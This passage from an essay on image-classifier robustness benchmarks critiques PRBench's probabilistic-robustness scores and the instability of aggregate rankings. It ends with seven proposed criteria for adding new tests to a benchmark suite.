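where $\delta$ is random noise within a limit $\gamma$. One of their scores is the mean of this probability over the test images. Another, ProbAcc, is the share of images whose probability is at least $1-\rho$. With $\rho=0.01$, an image passes if no more than one noisy version in a hundred fools the model.

That requirement makes sense when a sensor has random noise and there is no attacker. A user who can accept one error in a hundred has no reason to reject a model just because a rare change within the limit causes an error.

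The benchmark covers 229 models and 13 training methods. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and usually more than methods designed for the purpose. But their probabilistic scores count only images that the model classified correctly to begin with. The last two columns below correct for this by multiplying the mean probability by clean accuracy, which gives roughly the share of all images that the model gets right under noise. All the networks are ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10:

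| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | PR, noise 0.03 | PR, noise 0.12 | All images, noise 0.03 | All images, noise 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
| Adversarial (projected gradient descent) | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 83.5% | 79.5% |
| AT-PR, which combines both aims | 86.35% | 44.01% | 99.68% | 95.46% | 86.1% | 82.4% |

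At a noise limit of 0.03, which is nearly 8/255, the adversarially trained network has a higher published score than the ordinary one, but its accuracy under that noise is about nine percentage points lower. It is more accurate only under much stronger noise. Zhang and colleagues argue that images a model misclassifies from the start shouldn't count as robust, which is reasonable. But leaving those images out of the score, rather than counting them as failures, favours models with low clean accuracy.

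They also combine accuracy, robustness, training time and other measures into one score. They rescale each measure so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, and the main version weights all measures equally. A method's score therefore depends on which other methods are included. Ordinary training takes 3 seconds per pass through the data, adversarial training 30 and AT-PR 160. Adversarial training scores 0.83 for speed when AT-PR is included but only 0.53 when it isn't, because the slowest remaining method takes 61 seconds.

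### Objections to adding tests, and replies

The most obvious objection to a larger suite is the computation it requires, which is much greater for attacks than for corruptions. One 80-step attack on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images takes four million gradient computations, more than the 3.75 million predictions that all of ImageNet-C requires, and each gradient takes longer than a prediction. One reply is to run only some of the tests. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026), which deals with time series classification, treats this as a search for a subset that preserves the full suite's ranking of models. That could save a lot of computation during development. But a subset that preserves the ranking of today's models may not do so for new ones, so the full suite still has to be run from time to time.

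Growth also breaks comparisons over time. If a suite adds a hard family, every model's mean drops, and a reader who compares an old paper with a new one may think models have become worse. Readers can already make this mistake with ImageNet-UA, which has two versions. Version numbers solve most of the problem if maintainers can re-test old models, as RobustBench's can. But maintainers cannot keep a copy of a commercial model such as GPT-4o, so they can re-test it only while the company offers it.

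Labels are a harder problem, because an altered image may no longer match its label, as Bartoldson's group found on CIFAR-10. Even unaltered test sets contain errors. Dehghani and colleagues cite a study that found wrong labels on 6% of ImageNet's validation images, and correcting such errors changed the ranking of models with similar scores.

Wrong labels can change a ranking even when they affect all models alike. In the example of models A and B with three families, if there are ten classes and half of the rotation labels are random, A's score on rotation stays at 10%, while B's falls from 45% to 27.5%. B is still better at rotation, but A now has the higher mean, 43.3% against 39.2%. Human checks can prevent this and also show what score a perfect model could reach.

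In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) used random labels in this way to test how stable existing rankings are. They compare a suite to an election in which the tests are voters and the models are candidates. Across 18 suites for language and images, those whose tests ranked the models most differently also had the overall rankings that were easiest to alter with such irrelevant changes.

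Ranking models by how often they beat each other doesn't solve the problem. In one of Zhang and Hardt's examples, two of three models tie over nine tests. When a fourth model is added, the first of the tied models beats it on six tests and the second beats it on all nine, so the second takes the lead even though no earlier result has changed. They adapt Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result about voting, to show that every reasonable way of combining rankings has some flaw of this kind.

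This is a strong argument against combining a varied suite into one ranking, but a much weaker one against having a varied suite. A suite made of copies of one test would give a perfectly stable ranking but no more information than that test alone. If models rank differently under fog than under stickers, users should see both rankings.

The last objection is that new tests may have little to do with the images a classifier will meet in use. LAION-C deliberately uses artificial distortions, and the case for them rests on novelty and difficulty, not on accuracy in any real setting. The likely reply is that nobody can list in advance everything unexpected a classifier will meet, so unfamiliar artificial distortions are a fair substitute. That is plausible for comparing models in general, but it doesn't help someone choose a model for a known setting.

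Even realistic tests can introduce unintended effects. When Dünkel and colleagues generated pictures with no snow or change of style, a ResNet-50 classified 68% of them correctly. After they trained the generator to imitate ImageNet's photographs more closely, accuracy rose to 74%, so the way the pictures were made changed the score by six points on its own. A generated test therefore needs unaltered pictures from the same generator for comparison.

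### How to judge a proposed test

Reviewers for Shift Happens looked at correctness, novelty and difficulty. Difficulty is a poor guide, since a test that defeats every model equally separates none of them. Maintainers could ask for the following instead:

1. **A named cause or attacker.** The proposal should say which camera fault, weather or person produces the change, and preferably how often. If the purpose is to imitate surprises in general, it should say that.
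2. **Labels that people have checked.** Several people should classify a random sample at every strength. If they find no invalid picture among 300, the true share is very probably below 1%. For attacks, the sample should come from attacks on the most robust models, which mislead people more often.
3. **Information that existing tests lack.** The proposer should run a few dozen varied models and compare the results with those of existing families, after allowing for clean accuracy. A test that puts the models in the same order as an old one can replace it or share its weight.
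4. **Calibrated strength.** Models should range from nearly perfect at the lowest strength to clearly worse at the highest, where people should still recognise the object. Attacks also need to be strong enough to trust. One noise-based method in PRBench kept 33.45% accuracy under a 20-step gradient attack and 0.0% under AutoAttack.
5. **An affordable cost.** The proposal should state the computing time for one standard model. An expensive attack could run on a fixed sample of images, with the margin of error beside the score.
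6. **A fixed version.** The images, or the attack's code and settings, should stay the same under one version number. Any correction gets a new number, and the maintainers test the stored models again.
7. **A separate column.** The new result should appear on its own, with clean accuracy next to it. If it later enters an average, the maintainers should publish the weights and let users change them.

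The stickers in LAION-C would be hard to reconcile with the second and fourth requirements, because people recognised only 29.1% of the stickered pictures on average and the highest strength hides nearly the whole object. The mosaics would fit those requirements better, since people got about half of them right and the best models did no better than the best people. Neither distortion has a named cause, so both belong in a column for unfamiliar distortions, outside any average that a camera maker would use to choose a model.
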